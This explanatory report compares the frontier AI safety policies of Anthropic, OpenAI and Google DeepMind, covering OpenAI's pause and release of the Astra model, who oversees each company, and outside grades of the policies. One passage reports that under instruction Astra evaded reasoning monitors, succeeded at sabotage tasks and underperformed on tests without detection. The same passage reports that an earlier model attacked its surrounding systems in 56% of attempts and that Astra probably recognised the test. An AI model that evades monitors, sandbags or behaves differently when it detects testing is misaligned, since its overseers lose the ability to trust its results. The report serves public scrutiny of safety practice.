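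On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described stricter isolation, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements, but other work on the model could continue.

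OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. Staff were expected to pause an activity if an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

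OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both sets of results. OpenAI did not use Irregular's finding to argue against the Critical designation, though it could have.

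OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and added classifiers and live monitoring that could stop a task. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI also admitted a weakness in its monitors, which rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. OpenAI responded that Astra behaved better when nobody asked it to misbehave. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried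 to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, thought Astra had probably recognised the test. He would have found a partial fall more reassuring than a sudden drop to zero. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

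### Whether the policy caused the slowdown

The policy does not fully explain the slowdown. OpenAI says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, and its August announcement cited both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. However, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The policy's effect is clearest in the measures OpenAI added after 7 August, which included monitoring all of Astra's work with tools and applying the strictest security to Astra workloads. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

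A comparison with Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect of the policy either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also found evidence that its models broke into real systems during tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that August that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. OpenAI, which still had a rule about halting, slowed down, while Anthropic, which had dropped its commitment, did not. But the two companies also had different incidents and models.

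Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on the meaning of "halt further development". On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified a standard for Critical safeguards, which it didn't do. On a looser reading, the new security requirements were themselves the standard, and work that met them could continue. OpenAI could also argue that the rule applied only once it had confirmed the designation, although its framework requires extra safeguards for models that it only forecasts will reach Critical.

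OpenAI is partly responsible for the ambiguity, because updating its framework on time could have settled what the standard was. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while the company was still rewriting the framework.

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of not following its own safety commitments, which California law had made binding, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3 Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026).

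Mowshowitz agreed with the Critical designation and didn't think releasing Astra was irresponsible, but he did think it irresponsible of OpenAI to present the model as so well aligned. He also doubted that such pauses would achieve much. OpenAI had begun training another internal model on 28 August, and within about a week was using it to solve a major open problem in mathematics. If a company can get a generation ahead that quickly, it loses little of its lead by pausing for two weeks. That matters less if the pause is meant for repairing the safeguards, as OpenAI said it was, but then its value depends on how good the repairs are.

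### Google DeepMind's conditional response

Google DeepMind has left more to its own judgement. Under the February 2025 version of its policy, a model that had reached a CCL could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had approved its safety case, a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the available protections weren't good enough, the company's response might include pausing deployment or further development, but it did not commit to either.

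That version also made Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind reasoned that some protections, especially security, do little for society if thieves can take an equally dangerous model from another developer. Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around the same idea a year later. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, raised the security level for three types of danger to "2+", as Rijo reported. That is still well below the level that Anthropic recommends against state-level theft.

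## Who checks the company, and how outsiders graded the policies

The companies themselves made almost every judgement described so far, including whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. In its template, METR asks whether outsiders can verify and criticise those judgements, and what prevents a company from changing its rules hastily or secretly.

### Who decides, and who can overrule

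At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what to do with the models it covers. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only receive the report afterwards, except in the marginal-risk cases that need their approval.

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides what its wording means, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Having one named official responsible for the policy helps, but that person may end up investigating their own decisions. Anthropic therefore lets staff report a breach anonymously and choose to report it to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a board member. The board hears about all such reports every quarter. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach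 that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public.

Staff can also compare the public Risk Report with the private one. Anthropic used to promise the unredacted version to all employees with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised that version to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive.

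OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited power. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group can't "filibuster", so leadership can decide without waiting for its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's policy doesn't spell out a similar power for its board.

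Google DeepMind doesn't name anyone. The governance section of its framework, added in April 2026, is a single paragraph in which Google calls its internal structure "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities "clearly defined" without defining them. Elsewhere, the framework leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit, still criticised "a lack of clear decision-making authority". The institute couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release against the wishes of senior executives. Google may have a good process, but outsiders don't know whom to hold responsible if it fails.

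| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the final decision? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can overrule it? | No one named; board and Trust approval needed if marginal risk plays a major role | The board | Not stated |
| Must an outsider check compliance? | Yes, about once a year, on procedure only | No | No |
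| When must outsiders review the company's risk assessment? | If a heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold, or if the Trust asks | Never | Never |
| When must changes to the policy become public? | By the day they take effect | No deadline | No deadline |

### When a company must let outsiders in

A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance each year, but the review covers only the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, for example, but not that its conclusions were right. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the review's results.

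It has published failures before. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

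Anthropic judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them, so Anthropic deserves credit for admitting them. But it also loosened the rules in response, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed safety margin. It argued that rushing tests made them worse, and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. Both arguments are reasonable, but a company that writes its own rules can always loosen them after a breach.

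External review of the Risk Reports is a more thorough check. The reviewer sees a version with almost no redactions and publishes a commentary on the reasoning, the conclusions and whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic must arrange a review when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its AI research threshold and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy.

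These conditions are narrow. If a model could help design new biological weapons but was below the AI research threshold, Anthropic could redact its report heavily without having to arrange a review. The main safeguard is the Trust, which since April 2026 has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, although that review may be private. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. They can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI companies.

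It isn't clear whether Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 makes the next review compulsory. Read literally, the first condition requires a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not base its declaration on any current model. But Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes external review of its Risk Reports, so the company would struggle to justify skipping that review. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

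Timing also limits what reviewers can achieve. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have already approved it, so reviewers can embarrass the company but can't delay its decision. Anthropic calls this an experiment and says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report. METR's November review of the August report, which readers had to take partly on trust because of the redactions, covered models that Anthropic had not placed past the threshold, so the two conditions didn't require it.

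OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them and they are available. Google DeepMind may involve outsiders "where appropriate". These testers examine a model or its safeguards, but no outsider has to assess the company's decision. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. It also found that both companies had offered to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

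The law might provide a stronger check. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. But OpenAI designates a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for this law, and Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in separate documents. A company could therefore break a promise in the policies compared here without necessarily breaking one that the state can enforce.

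### How the policies change

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list the differences. It doesn't have to give advance notice or ask for comments, so outsiders may first see a change on the day it takes effect.

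Some of the changes, such as the Trust's new powers in April, strengthened the policy. The changes to the AI research threshold, which Anthropic revised in April and again on 8 July, are harder to judge. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slow down and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate.

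This change may well be a sensible clarification, since Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". But it took effect one week before the cut-off date of the Risk Report that judged Anthropic's models against that threshold. METR wanted something to prevent hurried changes, but Anthropic's rules would allow it to change a threshold just before applying it.

The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to OpenAI's framework and leadership decides, as with the company's other safety decisions. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but does not promise to update it or to publish changes by any deadline. The April 2025 text was 16 months old when the company announced a rewrite. OpenAI must, however, publish material changes to its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, within 30 days of making them, along with its reasons.

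Google also reviews its framework at least once a year and checks whether it has followed the framework. It sends the results to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" but doesn't promise to publish them. The current version of the framework lists its own changes but gives only dates for earlier versions. Anthropic is the most open of the three companies about changes to its policy, though it also makes them most often.

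### Counting the commitments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counts how many of twelve companies' policies contain each of nine elements. All twelve policies have some form of accountability, nine policies have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contain all nine elements. METR has not graded the policies against its template.

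The count treats strong and weak commitments the same. For example, to qualify on accountability, a policy only has to express an intention to set up oversight. The count is also based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the commitment to pause. Version 3.4 would qualify only if its two conditional promises to delay are enough.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the same twelve companies in much more detail. They drew 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% to 100%. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

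Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A company could score 51% by copying the best existing policy on every criterion, and Anthropic's score was about two thirds of that.

The three companies differed most on governance, where Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 11%. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to document a role like that of a dedicated executive risk officer. Google DeepMind scored low even though METR had credited it with accountability measures, which shows how little one can learn from METR's count.

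Stelling and colleagues concede that they too measured the presence of commitments more than their quality. A company could score well for defining its thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch anything dangerous. The team also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The team's scores for Anthropic, like METR's count, are for version 2.2 of the company's policy. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

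GovAI also has a grading rubric, with seven criteria and grades from A to F. Stelling and colleagues point out that GovAI proposed it in 2024 without applying it to any company.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The newest grades are in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including answers to a survey that all three companies completed. A panel of seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. The experts chose how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

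| Assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, December 2025: elements present | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025: overall | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025: governance | 49% | 35% | 11% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026: overall | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026: safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
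| Future of Life Institute, July 2026: governance and accountability | B | C | C- |

Both sets of scores put the three companies in the same order, but Google DeepMind is close behind OpenAI in the index and far behind it in SaferAI's scores, where it is one point below Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only what a company commits to in its framework, and that Google DeepMind often uses discretionary wording. The index also gives credit for testing, research and other safety work. SaferAI's scores are therefore better for finding out what a company has promised, while the index gives a broader view of its behaviour.

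The index's overall grades also reflect matters that have little to do with scaling policies, such as watermarking, user privacy and military contracts. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The grades for safety frameworks and governance are therefore more useful here.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave all three companies a C+ for their frameworks. Anthropic then dropped its commitment to pause, yet its grade rose to B-. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. But the panel credited Anthropic's detailed thresholds, its responsible officer and its promises of outside review. The rise may mean little, because it is a small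 change in an average of a few people's grades and the panel had gained a new member.

The reviewers also praised Anthropic's commitments to third-party checks, but one noted that its safety tests had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

The institute urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable and to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. It also wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and accept independent audits. According to the index, all three companies and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the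 voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

In November 2026 the signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They were judging the company's conduct, not its policy document. Their verdict doesn't contradict Anthropic's first place in these rankings, because the company with the best policy of the three could still be unsafe.
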